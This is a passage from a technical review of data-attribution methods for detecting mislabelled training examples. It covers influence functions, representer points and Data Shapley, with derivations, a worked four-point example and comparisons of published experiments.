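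In their main theorem, they prove that the effect of a small change in one example's weight, accumulated over every step of training, converges to the influence formula plus a component in directions where the objective is flat. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it assumes that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, training settles into a minimum quickly enough, and the curvature at the minimum is either zero or not too close to zero. They prove a similar result in a second theorem by treating the trained parameters as random draws concentrated around the lowest values of the loss.

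This is a better justification than the original one, but it covers an idealised form of training. Practitioners often stop training a network long before it converges, and the theorems don't establish how accurate the formula is at that point. In an experiment on a dataset of concrete strengths, the correlation between the formula and the step-by-step calculation rose during training, reaching about 90% late in the run. *MAGIC* (2025) instead computes the exact effect of a weight change through the whole training process, on the grounds that the closed formula is accurate for convex models but unavailable for deep networks.

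Nearly all of this dispute concerns how a training example affects other predictions, where the method must correctly rank small positive and negative effects. Self-influence is less delicate because it has only one sign and is largest where an example's gradient is large. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* applied it to a simple network trained on the original MNIST labels and judged 16 of the 20 highest-ranked images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. The review doesn't give the same count for the 20 images with the highest training loss, so we can't tell whether the Hessian was worth computing.

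## Scoring examples with representer points

Representer points use only first derivatives, so they avoid the inverse Hessian that influence functions need. When a model trained with a suitable penalty has converged, its last layer is a weighted sum of the training examples' features. Yeh and colleagues use this fact to derive each example's weight. With the usual classification loss, ranking examples by these weights is the same as ranking them by training loss.

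### The theorem and its proof

Let fᵢ be the features that a network's earlier layers produce for input i. The last layer multiplies fᵢ by a matrix Θ to produce one output per class, Φᵢ = Θfᵢ, and the softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to 1. A logistic regression has no earlier layers, so fᵢ is the table row itself.

Training minimises the average loss plus an L2 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared entries of Θ:

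(1/n) Σ Lᵢ + λ‖Θ‖².

At a stationary point, the gradient with respect to Θ is zero:

(1/n) Σ ∂Lᵢ/∂Θ + 2λΘ = 0.

The loss on example i depends on Θ only through the outputs Θfᵢ, so the chain rule gives ∂Lᵢ/∂Θ = (∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ)fᵢᵀ. Solving for Θ then gives

Θ = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ, where αᵢ = −(1/(2λn)) ∂Lᵢ/∂Φᵢ.

Multiplying both sides by the features fₜ of a test point gives the theorem:

Θfₜ = Σ αᵢ(fᵢᵀfₜ).

The proof requires the penalty because, with λ = 0, the gradients would still sum to zero but Θ would no longer appear in the equation. The other conditions are mild. The loss needs only a first derivative, and the theorem holds at any stationary point with no restriction on the earlier layers. Older representer theorems covered a narrower class of models at their global minimum.

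Hammoudeh and Lowd write the penalty with λ/2 instead of λ, so their formula for αᵢ has no 2. Most software adds an unpenalised intercept to each output. The formula for αᵢ then stays the same, but the weighted sum gives the output minus its intercept, and the weights for each class add up to zero. Neither difference affects how the weights of a given fitted model rank its examples.

### Weights and representer values

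Each training example has a representer weight, αᵢ, which does not depend on the test point. Multiplying this weight by the similarity between the training example and a test point gives the representer value, αᵢ(fᵢᵀfₜ). A positive value raises the test point's output for a class, and a negative value lowers it.

In the four-point dataset, λ is 0.25 and n is 4, so 2λn = 2 and each weight is half the residual. The last column of the table gives representer values for a test point at x = 2.

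| x | Recorded label | Residual | Weight α | α times x | Representer value at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −0.667 | −0.333 | 0.667 | 1.333 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.833 | −0.417 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.833 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| 2 | −1 (flipped) | −1.333 | −0.667 | −1.333 | −2.667 |

The fifth column adds up to 1/6, which is the fitted θ, and the last adds up to 1/3, which is the model's prediction at x = 2. The three correct points raise that prediction and the flipped point lowers it.

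Representer values can help an inspector trace a wrong prediction to mislabelled training examples. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that classified animal photographs. It had misclassified 15 of 181 antelope test images, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest negative influences on the antelope output. Each of the four contained an antelope but was labelled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant.

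Checking a whole training set requires one score per example, and the weight αᵢ can serve as that score. With several classes, αᵢ has one entry per class, so Yeh and colleagues rank examples by the absolute value of the entry for the recorded label.

### Why the order matches training loss

Let p be the probability that the model gives to an example's recorded label. The softmax cross-entropy loss is −ln p, and its derivative with respect to the output for the recorded label is p − 1. The weight for that label is therefore

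α = (1 − p)/(2λn).

The denominator is the same for every example, and both 1 − p and −ln p fall as p rises. Ranking examples by representer weight therefore gives the same order as ranking them by training loss on the same regularised model. The equivalence also holds for two-class logistic regression with a single output, and for squared error, as the four points illustrate.

Both scores rank the examples in the same order, so they must give the same result on any measure that depends only on order, such as the recovery curve or AUC. Their results can differ only under a rule that uses the sizes of the scores, such as OpenDataVal's clustering cut-off, which might split the ranking at a different place for each score.

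The equivalence also answers a question from one of the conference reviewers of the draft by Yeh and colleagues. The reviewer asked why an influential example should be likely to have a wrong label, since the examples with large positive values in the paper's figures looked correctly labelled. The size of the weight is informative because it measures how far the fitted model still disagrees with the recorded label. The sign doesn't help, because 1 − p is never negative and every example therefore supports its own recorded label. The model can also disagree with the correct label of a difficult example, so such an example can have a large weight, just as it can have a large training loss.

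Self-influence for logistic regression is (1 − p)² times leverage, so it would rank examples in the same order as their representer weights if every example had the same leverage. Suppose one row has p = 0.05 and another has p = 0.40 but three times the leverage. The first row ranks higher by representer weight (a ratio of 0.95 to 0.60), but the second ranks higher by self-influence (a ratio of 0.90 to 1.08).

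Koh and Liang's Enron experiment is therefore indirect evidence about representer points. Training loss did worse than self-influence in that experiment, and representer weights would have produced the same curve as training loss because the model was a penalised logistic regression.

Some rankings use each example's representer value for itself, αᵢ(fᵢᵀfᵢ), instead of the weight. This multiplies the residual by the squared length of the features, which is a crude form of leverage. In the four-point dataset, it moves the correct point at x = −2 from last place to second, the same rank as under self-influence. In tabular data, the squared length depends on the units. Recording a distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies that column's contribution by a million, so the column could determine the whole ranking. The inverse Hessian in self-influence largely cancels such changes of unit.

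### Fitting the labels or the model's outputs

Yeh and colleagues give two ways to obtain the last layer. The first is to train it on the recorded labels with the penalty, as in the proof. The second, for explaining a network that is already trained, possibly without a penalty, is to refit the last layer to reproduce the network's own output probabilities. They do this because retraining on the labels could change the network's behaviour.

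The second way is a trap for anyone checking labels. If the original network gives class j a probability of qⱼ and the refitted layer gives it pⱼ, the weight for that class is

(qⱼ − pⱼ)/(2λn).

The recorded label no longer appears in the formula. The weight now measures how much the penalty changed the network's prediction.

Suppose a photograph of a car is labelled "horse". The original network gives "horse" a probability of 10%, and the layer refitted to the network's outputs gives it 15%. The photograph's weight is then proportional to 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05. A correctly labelled horse whose probability fell from 98% to 93% has a weight proportional to +0.05, so the two photographs have weights of the same absolute value. If the layer had been fitted to the labels instead and also gave 15%, the mislabelled photograph's weight would be proportional to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, which is high enough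 to attract attention.

On the four-point dataset, the fitted slope without a penalty is 2/10 = 0.2. Refitting to that model's predictions with the penalty gives θ = 1/6, exactly the slope that came from fitting the labels with the penalty. But the weights are now −0.033, −0.017, 0.017 and 0.033. The flipped point ties in size with the correct point at x = −2, so we can't tell from the weights which label is wrong. Two sets of weights can therefore reproduce the same model exactly even though only one is useful for finding errors.

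This is possible because different sets of weights can reproduce the same model. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) show in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers* that some changes to the weights leave every prediction unchanged. Such changes always exist when there are more training examples than features, as is usual for tabular data.

The problem is less serious when the original network has memorised its training set. Its output for each example is then close to the recorded label, right or wrong, so fitting the outputs is nearly the same as fitting the labels. The problem is most serious when the network has not fitted the wrong labels, although that is when training loss works best for finding them.

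In a short implementation by the GitHub user Shiina18, the kind of weight depends on one argument, a table of target probabilities. The code computes the weights from the difference between those targets and the refitted model's predictions. To check labels, a user has to supply a 1 for each example's recorded class and a 0 for the others. If the user supplied the original model's probabilities instead, the code would run without an error message but return the wrong kind of weight.

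### The automobile and horse test

In their own test of label checking, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on CIFAR-10 images of automobiles and horses, then fitted a logistic regression to the recorded labels, including the flipped ones. They used the same penalty, λ = 0.01, for every method and averaged the results over five random splits.

Representer weights and influence functions recovered the same share of the flipped labels, and both recovered more than random order did. Test accuracy after retraining was higher with representer weights. The paper plots both comparisons as curves but doesn't give recovery percentages in the text.

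The text mentions four orderings but describes only three: representer weights, influence and random order. The fourth was probably training loss. According to a reviewer, an earlier version of the experiment, on handwritten 1s and 7s, compared Yeh and colleagues' draft method with loss, influence and random order. That draft apparently ranked each example by its representer value for itself, which can give a different order from loss. The published version ranks examples by weight, so a loss curve from the same regularised model should coincide with the representer curve.

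The tie in recovery is less informative than it looks, because the initial model's accuracy was only 55%. If its mistakes were unrelated to the flips, its predictions would differ from 55% of the wrong labels and 45% of the right ones. Checking only the examples where they differed would give a precision of 0.22/0.49, or about 0.45, compared with 0.40 for checking in random order, so any score based on that model's residuals had little information about which labels were wrong.

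The accuracy result is harder to explain. For the same number of corrections, accuracy rose faster with representer points than with influence functions, although one would expect influence functions to find the more damaging errors first because they add leverage. Yeh and colleagues also don't specify whether their influence score was self-influence or influence on a held-out loss, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of leverage.

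The reviewer also noticed that, in the draft, training loss and influence had both found more errors than random order after the inspector had checked 15% of the data, yet random order gave the more accurate retrained model. This is possibly because a ranking can find errors mainly in one class. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 automobiles and 1,000 horses, with 40% of each mislabelled as the other. Correcting 200 errors among the automobiles alone leaves 1,200 images labelled "automobile" and 800 labelled "horse", which biases the model towards automobiles. Correcting 100 errors in each class keeps the labels balanced.

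### Computing time and zero scores

Speed was one of the main arguments for representer points. Yeh and colleagues timed them against influence functions on 50 test images from CIFAR-10 and 50 from the animal photographs.

| Dataset | Influence functions, per test image | Representer points, one-off refit | Representer points, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 s | 7.1 s | 0.10 s |
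| Animal photographs | 173 s | 12.4 s | 0.19 s |

At these rates, explaining 1,000 CIFAR-10 predictions would take about 74 hours with influence functions and under two minutes with representer points.

Label checking involves no test images, so most of this advantage disappears. If the last layer is small, one matrix inverse is enough to compute all the influence scores. Computing representer weights requires the fitted layer and one pass through the training set, but so does computing the training loss, which gives the same ranking. A penalised logistic regression is already in the right form, so it doesn't need refitting.

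Yeh and colleagues also found that influence functions are sometimes uninformative. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, over 300 had an influence of exactly zero from every training image. For roughly 200 more, the largest influence was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸. Influence on a test image's loss includes the gradient of that loss as a factor, which shrinks toward zero when the network is almost certain of the right answer. Representer values decompose the output instead of the loss, so they stay well above zero.

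This advantage doesn't carry over to label checking either. The representer weight contains the gradient of the loss on the training example, so if the model fits that example perfectly, both the weight and the self-influence are zero. The penalty prevents all the weights from vanishing at once, because they have to add up to Θ, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular mislabelled example keeps a large weight.

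### Convergence and the choice of layer

The theorem holds exactly only at a stationary point. If training stops while the gradient with respect to Θ is still some small matrix g, the proof gives

Θ = Σ αᵢfᵢᵀ + g/(2λ).

A leftover gradient causes a larger error in the weighted sum when the penalty is small. With λ = 0.001, a leftover of 0.001 in one entry of g makes the weighted sum differ from the corresponding entry of Θ by 0.5.

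Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that ordinary training rarely brings the last layer to a stationary point. To fix this, Yeh and colleagues recommend freezing the earlier layers and continuing to fit the last one with a more precise optimiser, such as L-BFGS or gradient descent with a line search. They tried this on the VGG-16 network, fitting its outputs with λ = 0.001. The procedure took less than a minute, and the probabilities rebuilt from the weighted sum correlated almost perfectly with the refitted model's probabilities. Shiina18's implementation uses plain gradient descent and allows up to 40,000 passes through the data to get the average gradient below one millionth.

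Checking labels requires less precision than explaining a prediction. Even before convergence, the formula for αᵢ gives a number proportional to 1 − p, so ranking examples by αᵢ still orders them by the current model's training loss. The leftover gradient makes the reconstruction of Θ inexact but does not affect this equivalence.

The penalty strength λ matters more, because it changes the fitted probabilities. A weak penalty may let the last layer fit the wrong labels, which makes the mislabelled examples' weights small. A very strong one pushes all the outputs towards zero and makes the weights nearly equal. Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, varied λ from 0.00001 to 0.1 and found that the top three training images for the same test image kept changing. They were studying explanations, but the order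 in which examples are inspected can change with λ for the same reason.

Representer points are also limited by using only the last layer. Hammoudeh and Lowd cite experiments in which some deliberate attacks on a training set were visible only in a network's first layer. For label checking, the restriction mainly affects the similarity fᵢᵀfₜ, which isn't part of the weight. The weight comes from the loss at the network's final output, to which every layer contributes. Yeh and colleagues can extend the theorem to a hidden layer by fitting its existing activations, but the resulting weights, like those from the refit to a network's outputs, don't contain the recorded label.

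### Later versions

Sui and colleagues also found that the original method gave nearly the same explanation for every test image in a class. Four test images had the same top three training images, in the same order, because examples with large loss gradients dominated the representer values. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe this preference for high-loss examples as a general tendency of gradient-based methods. It is a defect when explaining a single prediction, but someone checking labels needs only one ranking for the whole dataset.

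To fix the problem, Sui and colleagues moved the method closer to influence functions. Their version, RPS-LJE, doesn't refit the last layer with a penalty. It takes one small step away from the trained parameters, in the direction that raises the loss, and approximates how the gradient changes between the two positions. This brings the inverse Hessian into the weight. For a model with a single output, an example's contribution to its own prediction becomes

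(1/n)(Θ*fᵢ + rᵢ fᵢᵀH⁻¹fᵢ),

where Θ* is the last layer after the step, rᵢ is minus the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and H is the Hessian at Θ*. The second term is a residual times leverage, where self-influence has a squared residual times leverage. The first term is the model's output for the example. When the model contradicts a wrong label, the two terms have opposite signs and partly cancel, which works against finding the error.

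Sui and colleagues tested this score on three tasks. Their released code flips 20% of the labels in the image and text tasks and 30% in the credit task.

| Task | Model | Result for RPS-LJE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, horses against cars | ResNet-20, a small image network | About 3 percentage points (60 errors) more than the original method after checking 40% of the data |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | Bi-LSTM, a network for text | About 1 percentage point (35 errors) more than the other methods |
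| German Credit, good or bad risk | XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | Slightly ahead of influence functions |

The original representer point method was left out of the credit task because a tree ensemble has no last layer to refit with an L2 penalty. RPS-LJE could still be applied by treating the trees as a feature extractor followed by a linear sum. TREX, another adaptation of representer points to tree ensembles, replaces feature similarity with a similarity based on the trees' structure.

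The gains are small, and it is unclear which version of the original method they were measured against. Sui and colleagues describe that method as a refit to the network's outputs, but their formula for its weight contains the recorded label. If they ran the refit to outputs, the comparison understates what a fit to the labels can do. They also didn't compare against ranking by training loss, the simplest method, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the inverse Hessian improves on it. They reported that, for the original method, ranking by the weight and ranking by each example's value for itself selected the same examples.

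Tsai and colleagues place these methods in one family. They prove that any explanation satisfying a certain set of conditions must be a weight for the training example multiplied by its similarity to the test point. One of the conditions is that an example with no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other. Known methods differ in how they fill the two slots:

| Method | Weight | Similarity |
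|---|---|---|
| Representer points | Loss derivative after a refit to the model's outputs | Last-layer features |
| Influence functions | Loss derivative against the recorded label | Gradients, adjusted by the inverse Hessian |
| TracInCP (Pruthi and colleagues) | Loss derivative against the recorded label, at several saved stages of training | Gradients at the same stages |

For representer points, the classification lists the version that does not use labels, so software built on it may implement that version. For influence functions, it lists the weight under cross-entropy loss as 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the recorded class. Ranking examples by this weight alone gives the same order as ranking them by the original network's training loss, and requires no refitting.

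Tsai and colleagues also propose a new weight that sums the loss derivatives over all of training. In the version they ran, each term compares the network's prediction at that point in training with the recorded label. A mislabelled example that the network memorised late would therefore keep a large weight even if its final loss were zero. Neither the original representer weight nor the final training loss could identify such an example.

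Tsai and colleagues removed up to 10% of the training examples, starting with those that a method scored as most harmful to a given prediction, and measured how much the prediction improved after retraining. They didn't test whether the methods find wrong labels. With the similarity held fixed, the accumulated weight scored 3.26 on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, against 2.81 for the derivative at the recorded label, 2.27 for the refit to outputs and 0.14 for random removal. The order was the same on MNIST. They suggest that the final gradients are less informative because the loss has flattened out by the end of training.

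Another extension, *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models* (2023), covers penalties other than L2, including the L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that the weight keeps its formula and only the similarity changes. A practitioner could therefore fit an L1-penalised logistic regression to a table with hundreds of columns and still use the representer weights to rank the rows by that model's training loss.

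## Scoring examples with Data Shapley

Data Shapley measures how much an example changes validation accuracy, on average, when it is added to training sets of every size. This requires fitting many models, whereas influence functions and representer points score every example from one. The rule for averaging the changes comes from a 1953 paper by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Ghorbani and Zou wanted a fair way to pay people whose data goes into a model, and finding wrong labels was one of several other uses they tried.

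### The conditions and the formula

Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for a fair value φᵢ of training example i:

- If adding i never changes the utility of any subset, φᵢ is zero.
- If i and j change the utility of every subset by the same amount, φᵢ equals φⱼ.
- If the utility is the sum of two performance scores, φᵢ is the sum of the values for each score.

Accuracy is an average over validation examples, so the last condition, additivity, lets a user compute a training example's value for each validation example separately and then average those values.

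According to Ghorbani and Zou, any value that meets these conditions must have the form

φᵢ = C Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|).

The sum runs over every subset S of the training set that leaves out i, |S| is the number of examples in S, and C is a constant. The difference in square brackets is i's marginal contribution to S. There are (n−1 choose |S|) such subsets of size |S|, so dividing by this number averages the marginal contributions for each size.

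In fact, the three conditions also allow other formulas, including leave-one-out (LOO). An example that never changes the utility has a LOO value of zero, two interchangeable examples have equal LOO values, and LOO values add up across performance scores. Kwon and Zou (2021) prove in *Beta Shapley* that the conditions permit any weighted average of an example's marginal contributions at different subset sizes. LOO puts all the weight on the largest size. Adding a fourth condition, efficiency, leaves only Data Shapley. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total gain in utility, V(D) − V(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. Only equal weights for all sizes guarantee this, which makes C equal to 1/n.

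Equivalently, if we add the examples to the training set one at a time in random order, the Data Shapley value of i is the average change in utility when we add i. Since i is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, every subset size counts equally.

### The four points over all 16 subsets

For the four-point dataset, let the utility be accuracy on two validation points, one at −1.5 with label −1 and one at 1.5 with label +1. The utility is 1 when the slope θ is positive and 0 when it is negative. We set it to 0.5 when θ is zero or there is no training data.

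The slope has the same sign as the sum of x times y. The points at −2, −1 and 1 add 2, 1 and 1 to that sum, and the flipped point at 2 subtracts 2. This gives the utility of every subset:

| Utility | Subsets, by x |
|---|---|
| 1 | {−2}, {−1}, {1}, {−2, −1}, {−2, 1}, {−1, 1}, {−2, −1, 1}, {−2, −1, 2}, {−2, 1, 2}, all four |
| 0.5 | empty set, {−2, 2}, {−1, 1, 2} |
| 0 | {2}, {−1, 2}, {1, 2} |

When the flipped point joins the empty set, the utility drops from 0.5 to 0. When it joins a single correct point, the utility drops by 0.5 if that point is at −2 and by 1 otherwise, for an average change of −0.833. When it joins two correct points, the utility drops only if they are at −1 and 1, so the average change is −0.167. When it joins all three, the utility doesn't change. The average of these four changes is −0.375.

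| x | Joining 0 points | Joining 1 | Joining 2 | Joining 3 (LOO) | Data Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.458 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 2 (flipped) | −0.5 | −0.833 | −0.167 | 0 | −0.375 |

The values add up to 0.5, the gain from an empty training set to the full one. Only the flipped point has a negative value, so an inspector would check it first.

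Leave-one-out (LOO) gives the flipped point and two of the correct points the same score, zero. The full training set already gets both validation points right, so removing the flipped point cannot raise the accuracy. Removing one of the two correct points, at −1 or 1, doesn't lower it, because the other two correct points still outweigh the flipped one. An inspector who broke the three-way tie at random would have a one in three chance of starting with the error.

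LOO misses the flipped point partly because accuracy is a coarse measure. If the utility were minus the validation loss (half the squared error), removing the flipped point would lower the average loss from 0.281 to 0.031, and removing any correct point would raise it, so LOO would rank the flipped point as the least valuable. Data Shapley can find the error even with accuracy as the utility, because it includes small subsets, where one label is enough to change a prediction.

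### Does fairness help to find wrong labels?

Efficiency makes sense when there is money to divide. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) describes a clinical trial in which patients upload encrypted medical records and a buyer's payment is divided among the patients whose records were used. The shares have to add up to the payment. Someone checking labels only needs to rank the examples, and as Kwon and Zou point out, multiplying every value by the same positive number changes the total but not the ranking.

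The other conditions don't help much either. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) reports that researchers dispute the need for efficiency and additivity but regard the zero-value and symmetry conditions as fundamental. Those two conditions determine which examples should score zero and which should tie, but they don't require a harmful example to rank below a helpful one. The zero-value condition can even hide an error, because a mislabelled example that never affects a validation prediction scores zero, just like a correct example that adds nothing.

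Data Shapley finds wrong labels mainly because it gives weight to an example's contribution to small training sets. Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in datasets of 200 examples and compared the marginal contributions of flipped and correct examples at each subset size. The gap was wide for small subsets, but beyond about 150 examples the 95% confidence bands of the two groups overlapped on all four datasets they plotted. LOO uses only the largest subset size, where the gap had vanished.

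Large subsets are less informative because adding one more example usually changes the model less, and the estimate of its average effect is noisier. Weighting all subset sizes equally therefore mixes useful measurements with others that are mostly noise. Efficiency requires this weighting for reasons unrelated to labels. It suits label checking much better than LOO's weighting does, but nothing suggests it is the best choice. Beta Shapley drops efficiency to give small subsets more weight.

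### Truncated Monte Carlo

A table of 1,000 rows has about 10³⁰¹ subsets, so nobody can compute the formula directly for a general model. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by sampling random orders:

1. Train on the full training set and record its utility, V(D).
2. Shuffle the training examples and start from the utility of an empty training set.
3. Add the examples one at a time. After each addition, retrain the model and record the change in utility for the example just added.
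4. Once the utility is within a chosen tolerance of V(D), stop training and record zero for all the remaining examples.
5. Repeat with new random orders, averaging the recorded changes for each example, until the averages settle.

Suppose the algorithm adds the four points in the order 2, −1, −2, 1. The utility starts at 0.5 and is 0, 0 and 1 after the first three additions. The flipped point therefore gets −0.5, the point at −1 gets 0 and the point at −2 gets +1. Since the utility has reached V(D), the algorithm skips the last fit and gives the point at 1 a zero.

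Stopping early, called truncation, saves time because examples added late rarely change the utility much. Ghorbani and Zou set the tolerance by resampling the validation set and measuring how much the utility varies. With 1,000 validation examples and 90% accuracy, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, so there is little point in measuring an example's effect more precisely than that.

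Truncation can also hide errors. If the point at −1 comes first, the utility is already 1, so the algorithm stops and records a zero for the flipped point, although adding it next would have cut the utility to 0. Averaged over all 24 orders, the truncated values are 0.292, 0.167, 0.167 and −0.125. The flipped point still has the lowest value, but truncation has halved the gap between it and the next-lowest value. Real models seldom reach their final accuracy after one example, though on an easy dataset they may reach it early.

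Ghorbani and Zou measured the effect of truncation on synthetic data by computing marginal contributions only for the first 25% of each random order. The resulting values had a rank correlation of around 0.8 with the untruncated ones. They also compared truncated Monte Carlo with exact values for logistic regression on synthetic datasets of 4 to 14 examples, and found correlations between 98.4% and 99.5%. They could compute exact values because even 14 examples have only 16,384 subsets. This agreement is reassuring, but we can't infer from it how many random orders a table of 1,000 rows requires.

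### The cost in model fits

Without truncation, one random order takes n fits, about as many as LOO. A hundred orders over 1,000 rows take up to 100,000 fits, which is about 17 minutes at ten milliseconds per fit or 69 days at one minute per fit. In *Scalability vs. Utility*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found that the method could handle about 1,000 training examples with simple models such as logistic regression and shallow networks, but couldn't finish in a reasonable time on larger datasets or deep networks.

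Theory gives a number of orders that is always sufficient. To keep every value within ε of the truth with probability 1 − δ, Jia and colleagues quote

r²/(2ε²) × ln(2n/δ)

random orders, where r is the range of the marginal contributions. For 1,000 rows, an error of at most 0.01, 95% confidence and contributions between −0.5 and 0.5, this comes to about 53,000 orders, or 53 million fits.

Even an error of 0.01 would make the estimates too imprecise to be much use. If training on all 1,000 examples raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, the average value is 0.4/1,000 = 0.0004, and the permitted error is 25 times that. The bound is pessimistic, because most marginal contributions are far smaller than 0.5. In practice, people stop when the running averages stop changing much. Someone looking for mislabelled examples can stop even sooner, since only the order at the bottom of the ranking matters.

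### Gradient steps instead of refits

For models trained by gradient descent, Ghorbani and Zou propose a faster version, G-Shapley, which makes one pass through the data for each random order. It starts from random parameters and takes one gradient step on each example in turn. The change in validation performance after a step is that example's marginal contribution. With a thousand examples, each pass takes a thousand gradient steps instead of a thousand complete fits, although the model still has to predict the whole validation set after every step. The learning rate has to be higher than usual because the model has only one pass to learn from the data.

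A gradient step is a rough substitute for retraining. On synthetic data with 1,000 examples, G-Shapley's values correlated with those from truncated Monte Carlo at 0.94 to 0.97 for logistic regression and 0.80 to 0.88 for a small neural network. In the tests with flipped labels, the correlation was 0.62 on clothing images and 0.57 on flowers. Yet Ghorbani and Zou report that G-Shapley found the flipped labels about as well as truncated Monte Carlo.

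The two methods can rank the correct examples differently and still rank the same errors lowest. Gradient steps may also be good at exposing errors. Late in the pass, an example that the model already fits has a small gradient and barely changes the parameters, while a mislabelled one often has a large gradient and moves them in the wrong direction.

### KNN-Shapley

A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a label from the K training examples whose features are closest to the new input. It has no parameters to fit, and Jia and colleagues found a way to compute the exact Shapley values of its training examples without going through every subset of them.

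Their utility for one validation example is the number of its K nearest neighbours in the subset that have the right label, divided by K. To compute the values, sort the n training examples from nearest to farthest. Let mᵢ be 1 if the ith nearest has the validation example's label and 0 if it doesn't. When n is at least K, the farthest example has the value

φₙ = mₙ/n,

and the others follow one by one, moving inwards:

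φᵢ = φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K × min(K, i)/i.

The last factor, min(K, i)/i, is the probability that swapping example i + 1 for example i can change the utility. The swap can do so only if fewer than K of the i − 1 nearer examples have already joined. In a random order, the number that have joined is equally likely to be anything from 0 to i − 1, so the chance that it is below K is min(K, i)/i. If the swap does change the utility, the change is (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁)/K.

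For the four points, this example uses K = 1 and moves the validation points to −1.6 and 1.6 to avoid ties in distance. The flipped point is nearest to 1.6, followed by the points at 1, −1 and −2. The labels of the two farthest points don't match the label of this validation point, so both get 0. The point at 1 has a matching label and gets 0 + 1 × ½ = 0.5. The flipped point gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

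| x | Value for −1.6 | Value for 1.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.208 |
| −1 | 0.417 | 0 | 0.208 |
| 1 | −0.083 | 0.5 | 0.208 |
| 2 (flipped) | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |

The flipped point gains some value from the validation point at −1.6, which has the same label. It loses more value from the one at 1.6, where it is the nearest neighbour and causes a wrong prediction. Mislabelled examples generally lose value this way because they lie among validation examples of their true class.

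LOO for the same classifier is also quick to compute, but it is much less informative. Wu and colleagues show that for each validation example, the LOO value is zero for every training example outside the K nearest. With K = 5 and 100 validation examples, at most 500 training examples can have a nonzero LOO value, so in a training set of 10,000, at least 9,500 would tie at zero.

Sorting takes on the order of n log n steps per validation example, plus the time to compute the distances. Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on datasets of up to 10 million examples, far more than truncated Monte Carlo can handle.

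The speed comes from replacing the user's own model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, so the data values may differ from those for the user's model. Ghorbani and Zou computed the values of data from 22 British health centres for ten cancer-prediction tasks. The rank correlation between the values for logistic regression and those for a nearest-neighbour model averaged only 0.32. This difference may not matter much for finding wrong labels if the same errors harm both models, but the nearest-neighbour model has to work reasonably well on the features.

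Raw pixels make poor features for this purpose, so Wu and colleagues take features from a network pretrained on other images. They say that the network must be trained on a different dataset for the scores to remain true Shapley values. A network trained on the same dataset could also memorise the wrong labels and place mislabelled images near their wrong class, where they would look correct. Wu and colleagues found that switching between five pretrained networks made little difference compared with switching from Shapley to LOO.

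### Faster estimators from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to keep the user's own model and do fewer fits. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, start from the fact that only part of the training set affects any one prediction. In a decision tree, for instance, they count only the training rows that reach the same parent node as the validation example. Their estimator, LSMR-A, samples subsets of these relevant examples, trains on each distinct subset once, and reuses the result for every validation example to which it applies. They counted the fits until the values settled:

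| Model and dataset | Truncated Monte Carlo | LSMR-A |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, Iris flowers | 0.5 million | 0.2 million |
| Support vector machine, breast cancer | 4.9 million | 0.4 million |
| Weighted nearest neighbours, MNIST digits | 65.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Graph neural network, Cora citations | 23.8 million | 1.7 million |

The savings are large, but 200,000 fits is still a lot for Iris, which has 150 rows. The number is high partly because the stopping rule requires the values to change by less than 5% on average over 100 samples. The local values are also approximate, and their correlations with values computed from the whole training set are between 0.52 and 0.84. Yang and colleagues found that high-valued examples made good training sets, but their main experiments don't include flipped labels.

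*Fast-DataShapley* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trains a second network to predict the Shapley values of the training examples for any new test input. On MNIST, with only 100 training images, ordinary Data Shapley took 15,731 seconds and the paper's basic method took 2,353. Its fastest variant took 183 seconds, but it is unsuitable for checking labels. It groups similar training examples, treats each group as a single player, and aims to give every member the same value. A mislabelled image would therefore score about the same as the correctly labelled images in its group.

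When a nearest-neighbour model gives nearer neighbours more weight, the exact algorithm of Jia and colleagues takes on the order of n to the power K steps, too many to be practical with K = 5 and a thousand rows. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) gives an exact algorithm for models that predict numbers, and its running time after sorting grows only in proportion to n. This could help with checking a column of numerical labels, such as prices.

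### The 2019 flip tests

Ghorbani and Zou tested label checking on three datasets, computing the values with 1,000 separate validation examples each time.

| Data | Model | Training examples | Flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | Naive Bayes, which combines word frequencies | 3,000 | 600 |
| Flower photographs, five classes | Logistic regression on features from a pretrained network | 1,000 | 100 |
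| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts and tops against shirts | Small convolutional network | 1,000 | 100 |

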